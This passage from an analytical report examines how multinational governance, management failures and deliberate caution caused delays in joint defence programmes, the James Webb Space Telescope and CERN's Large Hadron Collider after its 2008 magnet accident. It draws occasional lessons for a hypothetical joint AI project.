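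The findings on schedules were much less favourable to co-operation. The 36 joint programmes still in procurement had slipped by an average of 28 months, and managers attributed about 11 of those months, or 39%, to co-operation. They expected 23 of the programmes to enter service late and blamed co-operation for at least part of the delay in 12 of them. The office concluded that the ministry was allowing for partners' effect on costs but not on timescales.

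Many of these delays came from bargaining between governments or from the companies they set up together. Waiting for partners to approve or fund the next phase accounted for 110 months across seven programmes, and weak industrial arrangements for another 78 months across six. For example, Germany cut its order for a radar that locates enemy artillery from 28 systems to five, which raised the price of each by a quarter. Negotiating a cheaper programme and getting it approved took 42 months.

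The 39% figure comes from British managers' accounts of their own programmes, and managers may prefer to blame a foreign partner. A national programme might also have waited for money or chosen a weak contractor, so removing the partners wouldn't have saved all 11 months. On the other hand, a manager might record a delay as technical when the problem came from a design that three countries had made more complicated. These errors have opposite effects, and the census doesn't show which is larger.

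### Two near experiments

The Multiple Launch Rocket System allows an unusually close comparison between one government and several producing the same machine. The United States developed this rocket launcher with contributions from Britain, France and Germany. American factories then produced it for the United States, while a group of four European countries set up their own production lines. European deliveries began in 1989, more than four years after American ones.

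Britain had expected the launcher in July 1986 and got it in December 1990. The National Audit Office attributed the late start of European deliveries to long negotiations over affordability and how to share the work. Each country wanted work in proportion to its order, with a balanced mix of technical jobs. Technical novelty can't explain much of the delay, because the Americans were already making the same launcher.

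The comparison still exaggerates the effect of governance somewhat. The United States had led development, so it was ready to start production first, and even a single European country would have needed time to build a factory. But the comparison does show that bargaining can delay a project by years even when the technology already works.

The Common New Generation Frigate allows a different comparison because one partner left. Britain, France and Italy had planned to build the warship, also known as Horizon, with a shared missile system. They disagreed about the radar, and the joint company they formed to build the ship never became a strong contractor. In April 1999 they gave up on the three-nation ship, and Britain started a national one, the Type 45. The expected in-service date had slipped from December 2002 to November 2007, and Britain's National Audit Office attributed nearly all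 of that five-year delay to co-operation.

Britain left the joint project in 1999 to build alone and commissioned its first Type 45 in July 2009. France and Italy continued together with a ship of their own, and Italy commissioned its first at the end of 2007, about a year and a half before Britain. The ships weren't identical, and commissioning doesn't mean that every weapon worked, but the British delay after 1999 suggests that some of the trouble would have arisen even without partners.

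Horizon also shows that joint projects can be easy to leave when each country can buy its own version. A NATO frigate and a jointly developed air-to-air missile had already collapsed after the partners found they wanted fundamentally different things. Cancellation may therefore remove some of the worst multinational projects from defence records, which would make having partners look less harmful than it is. The bias probably runs the other way for a single large machine like a space station, because a partner that leaves can't take the machine with it.

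It is also unclear whether more partners mean more delay. Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, found no evidence that development times for joint defence and aerospace programmes increased with the number of partner nations. A comparison of Airbus, which began as a European partnership, with Boeing gave a similar result. Hartley and Braddon had problems with their data, so they could have missed a real effect. Going from one nation to two could also add delay even if adding a fifth hardly matters.

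### Several agencies under one government

Even a project run by one government can have several decision-makers, and its agencies can have trouble working together, which matters when comparing it with multinational projects. When NASA and the US Department of Energy agreed to build a gamma-ray telescope together, the agreement on who would do what went through about 25 drafts. On another satellite, a university team that supplied two instruments often had to prepare duplicate design reviews and status reports for NASA and the Department of Defense.

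The National Research Council's 2011 study compared more than 100 American space missions launched between 1989 and 2009. On average, schedules grew most for missions with foreign partners, less for missions shared by several US agencies, and least for missions under a single agency. Most of the study is about agencies rather than nations, but this ranking is relevant to both.

The study also scored each mission's complexity, using 30 to 40 measurements such as mass, power and number of instruments. The shared missions were more complex on average. The study doesn't report how much of the difference in schedule growth would remain between missions of equal complexity, so the ranking is compatible with either a large or a small effect of governance.

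The study nevertheless presented NASA's international projects as a model for American agencies. According to the National Academy of Sciences' press release, *Earth and space science missions have fewer risks* (2010), foreign collaborations typically had more advance planning and clearer roles. NASA also preferred foreign contributions that were separate pieces of hardware with simple connections to the rest of the spacecraft. If international missions were better organised and still slipped the most, their greater complexity probably explains part of the delay. Another possible explanation is that even thorough planning cannot make up for the difficulty of working across borders.

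Joint programmes of the US armed services have a poor record too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Out of Joint* (2013) cites a study in the journal *CrossTalk*, which found that joint programmes between 1997 and 2005 were about twice as likely as others to have schedule, development or other problems. However, some statistical work on major Pentagon programmes has found no clear evidence that joint ones do worse.

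One possible reason for the poor record is that these programmes tend to be large. Moore, Novak and colleagues (2014), in *The Decline and Fall of Joint Acquisition Programs*, cite earlier research that found size didn't account for the extra cost growth. They propose a different explanation, which they compare to farmers overgrazing a common field:

1. Each service asks for custom features after the joint office has fixed the requirements.
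2. The office accepts many of them, because it fears that a disappointed service will leave.
3. The extra features create more work and more rework, so the developers become less productive.
4. The programme gets later and more expensive, and services start to leave anyway.

Each service gets the whole benefit of a feature it requests but bears only part of the delay, so the request can make sense for that service even if it is bad for the group. Governance could plausibly create the N′ − N part of a delay in this way, and the same could easily happen in a joint AI project if each member wanted its own languages, security rules or military uses.

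But the evidence for it is thin. Moore and colleagues built a computer simulation and calibrated it with data from one programme and the opinions of experts. They give other explanations too, including contractors who bid too low and developers who do the easy work first to show progress. A purely national programme can have both problems.

Dwyer's explanation has more to do with power. *The Cost of Jointness* argues that agencies make a joint programme more expensive by trying to keep or regain control over their own decisions. When one agency gains control, another loses it and responds. Each change disrupts the organisation and makes its decisions slower or worse. Dwyer and colleagues later developed this into a general model in *A model for understanding and managing cost growth on joint programs*. But they based the model on three case studies and set out to explain costs, not dates,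 so it gives a reason to expect delay but no estimate of its length.

### How much delay to blame on governance

For a project organised like ITER, a reasonable estimate is that multinational governance causes between 10% and 40% of the delay. The upper end comes mainly from the 39% figure in the British census. The lower end allows for national machines that were just as late and for managers who were too quick to blame their partners. That would be roughly one to five years of ITER's twelve-year slip since 2010.

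That range is a judgement, not a statistical result, and the true share could lie outside it. There is good evidence that the share is above zero, because bargaining and changed orders plainly caused long delays to the rocket launcher and the artillery radar. It is fairly likely to be less than half, since national machines and ordinary dams also run late, but the evidence here doesn't support a more exact figure.

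How much of a delay is due to governance also depends on how the partners organise the work. JET, which had a cash budget, suggests that governance may add almost no delay once construction has begun if one team has the money and the authority. The European rocket launcher suggests that governance can account for most of a delay when each country insists on its own share of the factory work.

These figures all leave out the time governments spend reaching an agreement before a schedule exists. JET's members took about two years to choose a site, and ITER's were deadlocked for about a year and a half over whether to build in France or Japan. The Eurofighter partners spent four years settling what the aircraft should do and which parts needed new development. Some of that time was well spent, since the NATO frigate and air-to-air missile projects collapsed after their partners had skipped the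 detailed stage. But a joint AI project could lose years this way without missing a scheduled date, and companies could keep training their own models while the governments negotiated.

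## Rework or reliability: the delays of the James Webb Space Telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope launched 90 months after the date in NASA's 2009 baseline, even though no foreign government had a vote on its design, budget or schedule. NASA added 52 of those months when it replanned the project in 2011, 29 in 2018, and the last nine after that.

How much the telescope gained from the extra time depends on how NASA and its contractors spent it. Finding a fault that would otherwise have gone undetected before launch made the telescope more reliable, while replacing a part that a technician broke only restored it to its earlier condition.

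### Budgets without reserves

In 2010 Senator Barbara Mikulski asked for an independent review of the project, and NASA appointed a panel led by John Casani of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The panel concluded in its *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (2010) that the delays came from budgeting and management, "not technical performance".

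The panel traced most of the trouble to July 2008, when NASA approved the telescope for full development. The project's budget did not cover problems the team already knew about, and nobody had recently added up the cost of the individual tasks. Goddard Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge, was supposed to keep at least 25% in reserve each year, but the reserve for 2009 was 17%. NASA's leaders thought the telescope had a 70% chance of launching by June 2014, but according to the panel it had no chance.

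When an unexpected problem used up the year's money, managers put off another task until the next year. The panel found that this typically made the task two to three times as expensive, because other work depended on it. If the people who make a bracket have to stop for lack of money, the people who fit it have less to do but still need paying. In 2008 the project put off $50 million to $70 million of work, which at that rate would have cost $100 million to $210 million later. That left less money for the following year's problems, so managers put off still more work.

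This part of the delay probably did not improve reliability and may have harmed it. The project kept postponing work on the spacecraft, the section that holds the engines, power supply and communications, so that it could pay for more difficult parts. The panel warned that engineers would then have to adapt the spacecraft to whatever the other teams had built.

The panel thought Webb could launch in September 2015 if NASA found about $250 million more in each of the next two years. NASA's 2011 plan set the launch for October 2018 instead. Some of the three-year difference may reflect more realistic planning, since the panel had also asked for larger reserves and a budget with an 80% chance of being enough.

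The panel's contrast between management and technology is slightly too simple. Most of the flight hardware hadn't been built by 2010, so there had been few chances to damage it. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2019) attributes the delays before 2011 to early technical problems and the contractor's performance, as well as low reserves and badly timed funding.

### Invention and planned tests

The panel concentrated on what happened after July 2008, but Webb's technology had already taken longer than expected. Between 2002 and 2008 the project struggled to develop several inventions, including lightweight mirrors that hold their shape at about −230°C. It spent more than $1.5 billion on this early work.

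The panel approved of that spending. Before committing to the full telescope, the team had shown that prototypes of the key technologies worked in realistic conditions, which the Hubble project hadn't done. The case that the time produced something useful is strongest for these years, because Webb couldn't have worked without the inventions. But they came before the baseline, so they aren't part of the 90 months.

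Planned tests don't explain much of the slippage either, because they were in the schedule from the start. Some were longer than they needed to be. Another team under Casani reviewed the test plan in 2010 and concluded, according to the NASA panel, that testing at Goddard could take ten months instead of 14, and the cold tests at the Johnson Space Center in Houston 90 days instead of 167. With shorter tests, NASA would know slightly less about how well the telescope would perform, but the team expected no loss to science.

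If Casani's team was right, about six and a half months of the planned testing had little value. When the cold test was run in Houston in 2017, it took roughly 100 days. A shorter test was also safer because it left more time to open the chamber, fix a fault and test again.

### The solvent, the wiring and the fasteners

In December 2016 the telescope was on track to launch in October 2018, with six months of schedule reserve, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2016). By early 2018 the reserve was gone. That April NASA set up an independent board under Tom Young, a retired aerospace executive, and NASA (2018) published the board's report with its own reply. In written testimony to Congress, Young (2018) identified three human errors at Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, that had a major effect on the cost and schedule.

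The first involved a cleaning solvent. In May 2017 some of the valves in Webb's thrusters were leaking too much, and Northrop Grumman decided that the solvent had probably damaged them. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the workers had unclear instructions and didn't ask the valves' manufacturer whether the solvent was safe. The thrusters went back to their manufacturer for repair. A technician then applied too much voltage to a part of one of the repaired thrusters, which delayed their reinstallation by another month.

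A month before the leaks were discovered, a technician connected some test wiring wrongly and applied too much voltage to the pressure transducers, sensors that help engineers monitor the fuel. An inspector should have caught the mistake but took the technician's word that the wiring was right. The transducers were beyond repair. Engineers installed new ones, but some of the welds were defective and they had to redo the joints by a different method.

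The most expensive mistake came from a precaution to protect Webb's sunshield, a stack of thin layers the size of a tennis court that travelled folded up under protective covers. Engineers worried that the fasteners on the covers might snag the sunshield, so workers tightened the lock nuts only until they were flush with the ends of the bolts, and the nuts didn't lock properly. In April 2018, after a test that exposed the spacecraft to noise like that of a launch, technicians found loose hardware inside it.

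Young described the fasteners as improperly installed, while GAO attributed the problem to a change in the design. The difference affects what would have prevented the problem, because closer supervision can stop careless work but doesn't help if workers are correctly following a bad instruction.

GAO gives the time lost to each problem, but neither GAO nor Young's board gives the cost of each, so the last column is an estimate. It is the delay in months multiplied by $34.7 million, the project's average monthly spending at the time. The board used the same method to convert 29 months of delay into about $1 billion.

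| Problem | Time lost (months) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking thruster valves | 2 | $69 million |
| Damaged transducers, with some sunshield assembly problems | 1.25 | $43 million |
| Tears in the sunshield, partly from poor workmanship | 2 | $69 million |
| Loose fasteners on the sunshield covers | 5.5 | $191 million |

Together, the errors in the table added almost 11 months and about $370 million. The delay announced in 2018 was 29 months, but 9.6 of those months were new reserve, and the project had also used up the six months of reserve it had in 2016. The work itself had therefore grown by about 25 months, and the errors account for roughly two-fifths of that.

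Much of the rest of the delay came from inexperience and slow progress. The first attempt to unfold the sunshield took 30 days longer than planned, and the project set aside up to three months of schedule reserve to account for what it had learned about folding it. In the nine months from July 2017, the team completed only about half of its scheduled tasks. Young listed inexperience with the sunshield as one cause of the delay, and his board thought NASA's dates were too optimistic (Spaceflight Now's *Webb’s launch delayed to 2021*).

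The 2011 replan accounts for more than half of the 90-month delay. The errors in the table account for only about an eighth, despite the attention they received.

The pressure to recover lost time may have made mistakes more likely. Young's board found that crews were tired and that the second shift had too few experienced people. Crews were scheduled to work six or seven days a week for 70% of the remaining work. In 2013, NASA also replaced a $56 million payment for success in orbit with fees that depended partly on cost and schedule. Officials told GAO that this encouraged the contractor to put cost and schedule ahead of exceeding the technical requirements.

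The management was also complicated, even though a single government was in charge. The NASA board called the reporting structure "complex, confusing, and inefficient". Some people thought Goddard's director was responsible for the mission's success, while others thought the director only had to provide staff and buildings. Casani's panel had complained about unclear responsibilities eight years earlier. An international council might have made this worse, but the management structure slowed the project a good deal even without one.

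### What Europe and Canada did to the schedule

The foreign contributions had little effect on Webb's launch date. Canada's guidance sensor and the European instruments arrived in 2012 and 2013. The European spectrograph was late, partly because its builders had to replace a cracked base, but the main American camera was late too. An American cooler for the instrument that Europe and the United States built together didn't arrive until 2015.

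By March 2016 engineers had finished assembling the instrument package. After that, the European and Canadian hardware was waiting for the spacecraft and the sunshield, which Northrop Grumman was building in California. Replacing a foreign partner with an American one would have saved no time at that stage.

The European Ariane 5 rocket was a more serious risk. NASA normally has detailed knowledge of the rockets that carry its missions and the power to stop a launch. For Webb, its launch experts had only an advisory role, although NASA had a formal say at certain launch reviews. This worried Young's board, particularly because an Ariane launch had gone wrong that January. The board wanted NASA to take the same responsibility as it would for an American launch, but NASA left that responsibility with the European Space Agency and agreed to work out a joint plan for a successful launch.

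The launch also posed a technical problem, because air trapped in the folded sunshield could strain the telescope as the rocket climbed and the pressure around it fell. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020) reports that American and European engineers designed new vents for the rocket's nose cone. Because of the new vents, engineers had to recheck whether some of the devices holding the sunshield were strong enough.

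In 2020 two flights of the Ariane 5, the rocket chosen to launch Webb, shook their cargo more than expected when the nose cone separated, and the rocket didn't fly again until July 2021. Webb's final slip, from 31 October to 25 December 2021, was only eight weeks, even if the rocket caused all of it. Most of the earlier slip, from March to 31 October, came from the pandemic and technical problems. Before the pandemic, NASA had estimated only a 12% chance of meeting the March date.

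Like the National Ignition Facility, Webb was years late without shared control. Shared control could still add delay. If seven governments had needed to approve the sunshield jointly, it might well have taken longer.

### Parts that had to work the first time

Webb had to be unusually reliable because it is too far away for a repair crew to reach. Hubble was closer, and astronauts corrected its faulty mirror in 1993, three years after launch. Webb also had to unfold in space. GAO counted more than 300 single points of failure (the figure usually quoted is 344), which are parts whose failure alone would damage the telescope or prevent it from meeting an objective.

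Suppose a mission depends on 344 parts, each of which works with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that all of them work is 0.999³⁴⁴, or about 0.71. If each part works with probability 0.9999, the probability that all of them work rises to about 0.97. A small improvement in every part can therefore make the mission much more likely to succeed, which is a reason to spend time on testing.

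Backups matter just as much. Webb had about 180 actuators, devices that release the parts held down for launch, and the failure of any one of them could have ended the science mission. Each was supposed to have two independent firing mechanisms. If each mechanism works with probability 0.999, the chance of at least one actuator failing is about 1 in 5,600, compared with about 1 in 6 if each actuator has only one mechanism. In September 2019, one of the two mechanisms on an actuator failed in a test, and engineers needed to know whether the others had the same weakness.

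More testing couldn't remove all the risk, because the whole telescope was too big to unfold in a chamber that reproduced the cold and vacuum of space. Engineers instead tested smaller parts in those conditions, unfolded larger sections at room temperature and relied on calculations for the rest. Young's board considered the sunshield's deployment the riskiest event.

Webb launched on 25 December 2021, and over the next two weeks its sunshield and mirrors unfolded successfully, despite some surprises. When switches meant to confirm that a sunshield cover had rolled up didn't trigger, engineers checked with other sensors. They also waited before tightening the sunshield because some of its motors were warmer than expected. They could safely pause because the telescope was stable between steps.

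The telescope has exceeded its requirements in several ways. Its images are as sharp as its mirror allows at wavelengths down to about 1.1 micrometres, compared with a requirement of 2 micrometres. It also has enough fuel for more than 20 years, about twice what NASA planned. Its problems have included a micrometeoroid that damaged one mirror segment more than expected in 2022, and friction in a mechanism that stopped one observing mode for more than two months. Webb is still observing, but it won't complete the five-year mission it was designed for until 2027.

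The late delays contributed little to Webb's good results. Contractors finished polishing and coating the mirrors in 2011, which determined most of the image quality a decade before launch. Webb had extra fuel largely because the Ariane launch was accurate and the telescope needed little course correction.

### What the repairs added

Testing almost certainly saved the mission from serious faults. Leaking thrusters could have wasted the fuel that keeps Webb in its orbit, and loose bolts might have jammed the sunshield. Launching without fixing them would have been reckless.

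But the test that revealed the loose fasteners was already in the plan, and the five and a half months went on the repair. If workers had installed the fasteners correctly, the same test would have found nothing wrong and the telescope would have been equally reliable months sooner. To put this in numbers, let

- q₀ be the probability of success if the original team had made no errors and launched on time,
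- q₁ be the probability of success with an error aboard that nobody found, and
- q₂ be the probability of success after the repair.

Let q₀ be the telescope's planned reliability, q₁ its reliability with the error left in, and q₂ its reliability after the repair. The value of finding the error is q₂ − q₁, while the delay's improvement on the original plan is q₂ − q₀. If q₀ and q₂ are both 0.95 and q₁ is 0.5, finding the error raised reliability by 0.45, but the repair only restored the quality that NASA had planned. A joint AI project could similarly lose a year replacing badly made cooling pipes in a data centre without making its models any safer.

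Repairs can also leave a machine slightly worse, because each one gives people another chance to damage it. A technician damaged one of the thrusters after its repair, and engineers who removed the sunshield covers in 2018 found tears and pinholes in them.

Engineers did use some of the added time to improve on the original plan. While one team repaired the covers, another worked on the frill, a skirt of material around the main mirror that blocks stray light. The frill had less slack than expected at very low temperatures and could have pulled on the outer mirrors and blurred the images, so engineers loosened it. Nobody had damaged the frill, so a telescope built exactly to the original design would have had the same flaw.

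Engineers were still checking this repair in November 2018, a month after the telescope had once been due to launch. The frill repair is therefore the best example of how delay made the telescope more reliable, although engineers might have found and fixed the flaw sooner if they had still been working to the October date.

The review also led to improvements. Young's board asked Goddard, Northrop Grumman and the institute that would operate the telescope what they would do to make success more likely if time and money were no obstacle. NASA adopted some of their suggestions and ordered audits to look for hidden faults. The 2018 cost estimate included $61 million for the board's recommendations and these improvements, about 7% of the $828 million increase. This is a crude measure, because some of the recommendations concerned communication and morale, and staff already on the payroll could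 do some of the checking. But it suggests only a small part of the added money was spent on making Webb better than planned.

### What evidence would settle it

Webb's success can't show that it needed every year it took. Suppose we think it equally likely that the added time raised the probability of success from 0.8 to 0.95 or left it at 0.8. A successful mission then raises our confidence that the added time helped from 50% to only about 54%, because success was likely either way.

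The history of each fault would be more informative. For each one we would want to know:

- who introduced it, and whether that happened before or during the delay
- which test or inspection found it, and whether the original plan already included that check
- whether it could have ended the mission.

The delay would be easier to justify if the original design had a fault that only an added check could have found, and harder if somebody damaged one part while repairing another.

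The published reports give some of these details for the best-known faults. Work on the hardware caused the solvent damage, the overloaded transducers and the loose fasteners. Planned activities exposed the tears and the loose fasteners. The frill problem and the risk that cables in the sunshield would snag were design flaws. Other faults are harder to classify. In early 2019 an amplifier and a processor in the communications system malfunctioned. NASA blamed the amplifier's malfunction on a subcontractor's poor workmanship, but by that October it still didn't know exactly what was wrong with the processor. GAO also reported that the telescope contained 501 bolts of a type that didn't meet its specification, but didn't show that any of them would have broken.

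The number of faults found in each round of testing would also help. Suppose three equally thorough rounds find 20, 10 and 5 faults. If each round finds half of those that remain, about five are left, and another round should find two or three of them. At some point the next round isn't worth the wait. If the rounds instead find 20, 19 and 21 faults, and repairs introduced most of the later ones, the project would gain more from careful work than from more time.

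The reviews of Webb don't include a count of this kind. The closest substitute is the project's list of risks, which had 50 entries in October 2019, three more than when GAO last reported. This could mean that the telescope was developing new problems as fast as engineers solved the old ones, or that the audits were finding problems that already existed.

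## Delay chosen for caution: CERN's restart after the 2008 magnet accident

An accident in the tunnel on 19 September 2008, nine days after protons first circulated, caused most of the delay before CERN's Large Hadron Collider began its high-energy research in March 2010. Like Webb's engineers, CERN had damage to repair, but it also searched the rest of its machine for faults. It found a second, more widespread fault and chose to run the collider at about half its design energy until engineers could fix it.

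### One bad joint

The collider steers protons with superconducting magnets, which carry current without resistance as long as liquid helium keeps them at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. If part of a superconductor gets too warm, it quenches, meaning it suddenly becomes an ordinary conductor and heats up. In each of the ring's eight sectors, a single circuit runs through all 154 main bending magnets. Heavy conductors called busbars link the magnets, and the ring has about 10,000 soldered joints between busbars.

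Lamont recalls in *The bumpy ride to the bump* (2022) that a transformer problem had stopped the beam by 19 September, while engineers were finishing the electrical tests of sector 3-4. The other seven sectors had already passed, project leader Lyn Evans told the BBC (2008). A joint between two magnets failed at 8,700 amperes as the engineers were raising the current to 9,300, about 10% more than the collider needed to reach its first planned energy.

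CERN Courier's *The subtle side of superconductivity* (2010) puts the joint's resistance at about 220 nanoohms, or billionths of an ohm. The specification allowed 0.6, and sample joints had averaged 0.2. Current I flowing through resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R. The day before, at 7,000 amperes, the joint had given off about 11 watts without harm. At 8,700 amperes it would have given off about 17 watts had its resistance stayed the same, but the heat raised the resistance, which produced more heat, until the joint was giving off nearly 9,000 watts.

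The rest took seconds:

1. The joint melted, and an electrical arc burned through the vessel that held the helium.
2. Helium rushed into the vacuum space that insulates the magnets from the warm tunnel.
3. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it.
4. The pressure tore some magnets from their anchors in the concrete floor, and as they moved they broke their connections to others.

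Engineers removed 53 magnet units from the tunnel and cleaned soot and flakes of insulation out of the beam pipes. The BBC put the repair cost at £14 million, which is small for a machine of this size, but the collider did not run for 14 months.

### Why nobody caught it

Four people had signed off on the joint, according to Steve Myers in *Seeking the Higgs boson*. CERN had named Myers its next director of accelerators fifteen hours before the accident. The protection system monitored the voltage along the busbars and shut down the circuit if the voltage reached 1 volt. At 8,700 amperes, a 220-nanoohm joint produces about 0.002 volts, so the system could react only once the joint was overheating.

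There were other signs, but nobody was looking for them. Sensors had recorded a temperature rise of 0.04 degrees during the test at 7,000 amperes. ATLAS e-News reports that Evans's team later found that a cooling valve near the joint had kept opening for an hour before the failure. Engineers learned from the accident that they could find bad joints from signs like these, and they then checked for them in the other sectors.

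### Haste, workmanship or design

There is some evidence that CERN hurried. Science Codex's *LHC to start at 3.5 TeV, so Tevatron not dead yet* reports that Evans had planned to commission the collider "to full energy in one go" to make up for two years of delays. CERN also circulated its first beam, in front of some 300 journalists, before it had finished testing sector 3-4. But if CERN had tested that sector sooner, the same joint would still have melted, just at an earlier date.

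If haste mattered, it probably did so when technicians were making the joints, which they had finished by November 2007 (Bordry (2011)). Myers suggests that evacuation alarms kept interrupting the work, and that a team returning to the tunnel may have skipped a joint and left it unsoldered. This is a guess, because the arc destroyed the joint. CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) states that the exact origin "will always remain speculative". Engineers reproduced similar defects in the laboratory, but only by departing far from the proper procedure.

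An unsoldered joint started the accident, but it doesn't explain why engineers had to remove 53 magnets. Lebrun (2009), in *The Sector 3-4 incident at the LHC*, traces the damage step by step and lists insensitive detection and undersized relief valves as causes, along with the missing solder. The detection and the valves were design decisions, although CERN had sized the valves for what it then thought was the worst possible leak.

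Experts at CERN disagreed about what was to blame. Lucio Rossi, who oversaw production of the magnets, concluded that the accident could have been avoided, according to Physics Today's *Did design flaws doom the LHC?* (2010). In a news story archived by News Sniffer, Myers accepted that more staff and quality control might have prevented it but doubted that it was a design error. He has also said that the electronics for a sensitive enough detector didn't exist when CERN designed the collider. Peter Limon of Fermilab, which had supplied some of the magnets, thought the design had flaws and that CERN could not remove all of them, according to Physics Today's *LHC repair plan points to weaknesses in original design* (2009).

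The most likely explanation is that poor workmanship started the accident and the design allowed it to spread. The evidence that haste caused it is weaker than the evidence for either of these.

### The second fault

By mid-October 2008, CERN didn't yet know why the joint had failed, and thousands of similar joints had passed the same test. CERN still decided to add early warning, pressure relief and stronger anchors before putting a high current through any part of the ring again (CERN, 2008).

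The new detection system reacts at 0.0003 volts instead of 1 volt. It can also find a joint with a resistance of just over 1 nanoohm. Engineers estimate that a joint needs well over 50 nanoohms to overheat as the failed one did. Engineers fitted larger relief ports to half of the bending magnets and left the rest for a later shutdown, because cutting the ports meant warming up the sector. They found two magnets in the ring with bad internal joints and replaced them.

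The more serious discovery was a defect in the copper that protects the superconducting cables. Each cable runs inside a copper bar, which normally carries no current. If the cable quenches, the current moves into the copper while the protection system drains the circuit, which takes a minute or more. At some joints there was a gap in the copper, and the cable beside it wasn't properly soldered to the bar. If such a joint quenched, all the current would stay in the thin cable, which could melt within seconds.

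A joint with this fault could pass every test at working temperature, because the cable carries the current well while it is cold. Engineers could find the fault reliably only by warming a sector and measuring the copper. According to Myers, about 15% of the connections had resistances five or six times higher than they should have been. That is too many to have been caused by one team being interrupted.

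The copper fault had been in the collider since construction, and the original test programme hadn't exposed it. CERN's delay therefore made the collider safer than it would have been if the first joint had been sound and it had started on time. Few of Webb's repairs left the telescope better than it would have been without the original problem.

The extra searching probably didn't add much to the 14 months. In December 2008 CERN expected the repaired sector to be ready for electrical tests by the end of June 2009, and beam returned on 20 November. The tests took up part of that period, and vacuum leaks added a few weeks' delay, according to a press report copied in Slashdot's *Large Hadron Collider Struggling*. Most of the shutdown was unavoidable. The energy at which CERN then ran the machine is the clearer example of chosen caution.

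### Why half the energy was safer

CERN had designed the collider for an energy of 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV) per beam. Higher-energy protons are harder to bend, so the current in the magnets has to rise roughly in proportion to the energy. At full current each bending magnet stores about 7 megajoules, and one sector's bending magnets together store about as much energy as 260 kilograms of TNT. Halving the current cuts the stored energy to a quarter.

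For a damaged joint, the benefit is even larger. When a quench occurs, the protection system switches a resistor into the circuit, and the current dies away with a time constant τ. If the current starts at I, a joint of resistance R receives a total heat of

I² × R × τ / 2

At a lower current, engineers can use a larger resistor without exceeding the permitted voltage. The larger resistor drains the circuit faster, so τ falls in proportion to I. The heat therefore varies with the cube of the current, and halving the beam energy cuts the heat to about an eighth. This is approximate because a joint's resistance rises as it warms.

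CERN's engineers used more detailed simulations to work out how much excess resistance the copper at a joint could have. *LHC Operation with Beam and Chamonix Outcome* (Myers 2010) gives results for several sets of assumptions. The last column of the table uses one set, which assumes that helium gas surrounds the joint. The relative heat comes from the formula above.

| Beam energy | Current (amperes) | τ (seconds) | Relative heat | Highest safe excess resistance (microohms) |
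|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 TeV | 6,000 | 50 | 1 | 80 |
| 5 TeV | 8,600 | 75 | 3.1 | 34 |
| About 7 TeV | 13,000 | 100 | 9.4 | 11 |

In the five sectors that engineers had measured warm, the worst remaining joint had an excess resistance of about 53 microohms. Because the measurements were imprecise, the true figure might have been as high as 78 microohms, which was too high for 5 TeV but just low enough for 3.5 TeV. In the harshest case the engineers simulated, the limit at 3.5 TeV was only 58 microohms, so even this energy wasn't safe on every assumption. They knew still less about the other three sectors, which they had measured only at about −190°C.

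### Running first and repairing later

CERN reached this limit in stages. In July 2009 Myers thought the joints could cope with 4 TeV. In August CERN chose 3.5, with a plan to move towards 5 once the operators had more experience (CERN's *LHC to run at 3.5 TeV for early part of 2009-2010 run* (2009)). By early 2010, when managers and physicists met at Chamonix in the French Alps, the engineers considered 5 TeV risky without repairs. They compared two plans:

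- run at 3.5 TeV for 18 to 24 months, then stop once and repair every joint for 7 TeV
- run for a few months, stop to repair the worst joints, and run at 5 TeV in 2011.

Myers's slides labelled the first plan "Minimum Risk" and the second "Higher Risk". The second might have needed almost as long a shutdown as the first, for a repair good only up to 5 TeV. Any stop required four weeks to warm the magnets and another four to cool them again. CERN chose the first plan. Myers (2010) added in *Outcome from Chamonix* that a long run would give engineers time to prepare the full repair carefully.

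CERN was cautious in other ways too. The first beams of 2009 went no higher than 1.18 TeV, and engineers finished installing the new protection system over the winter before they tried 3.5 TeV. For the first months of 2010, the operators kept each bunch of protons to about a fifth of its intended size. A team responsible for protecting the machine had to be satisfied with each increase before the operators made the next one.

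CERN then delayed the full repair for longer than it had planned. Myers had expected the long shutdown to start in the summer or autumn of 2011. But by the end of that year the detectors were recording signs of what might be the Higgs boson, the particle physicists most wanted to find. CERN's director-general, Rolf Heuer, made it the top priority to collect enough data to settle the question before the shutdown, so the last part of the delay had more to do with science than with safety.

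CERN also raised the energy to 4 TeV in 2012. According to Lamont, a detailed study had concluded that the chance of a joint burning out at 4 TeV was no higher than engineers had estimated for 3.5 TeV a year earlier. One reason was that the magnets had run for two years without a quench. CERN kept its risk tolerance about the same and raised the energy as it learned more.

On 4 July 2012 the two main detector teams announced the discovery of a new particle, which later data confirmed was a Higgs boson. The long shutdown began in February 2013, when engineers started work that would reinforce all of the roughly 10,000 joints. The collider restarted in April 2015 (Labmate Online's *Why is CERN's Large Hadron Collider Running Again?* (2015)). CERN chose to run it at 6.5 TeV because the magnets needed too much conditioning to reach 7 TeV, and it planned only 6.8 TeV for the next run (CERN).

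If CERN had repaired every joint before it ran the collider again, it would probably have discovered the Higgs much later. The engineers would also have had to start on the joints before they had finished designing and testing the repair. CERN seems to have lost little by running at reduced energy for those years, because later runs at almost full energy haven't so far revealed any fundamental particle beyond the Higgs, although nobody could have known that in 2010.

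### What the detector teams did in the meantime

The collider's detectors belong to separate collaborations of physicists, and the accident hadn't damaged them. In October and November 2008 the team at CMS, one of the two largest, ran its detector for about a month with its magnet on. It recorded around 270 million cosmic-ray events, mostly from muons, particles that form in the upper atmosphere and can pass through a hundred metres of rock. The physicists used the tracks to work out the exact positions of the detector's silicon sensors. Over the winter they fixed the problems that had turned up, and they did another long run in the summer of 2009. Lamont quotes the team's technical coordinator, Austin Ball, as saying CMS was in an "unprecedented state of readiness" when beam returned.

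The team could use the delay because its detector was finished and cosmic rays arrive whether or not the collider is running. It had done shorter cosmic-ray runs before the accident, so it would have learned some of this anyway. Cosmic rays also come mostly from above and arrive far less often than particles from collisions, so they were a poor test of the ends of the detector and of how it would handle high particle rates.

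The same months were less useful to researchers who needed collisions. A well-aligned detector didn't help doctoral students who were waiting for data to finish their theses. Some physicists went to work at Fermilab's rival collider, the Tevatron, at least temporarily.

### ITER's added tests

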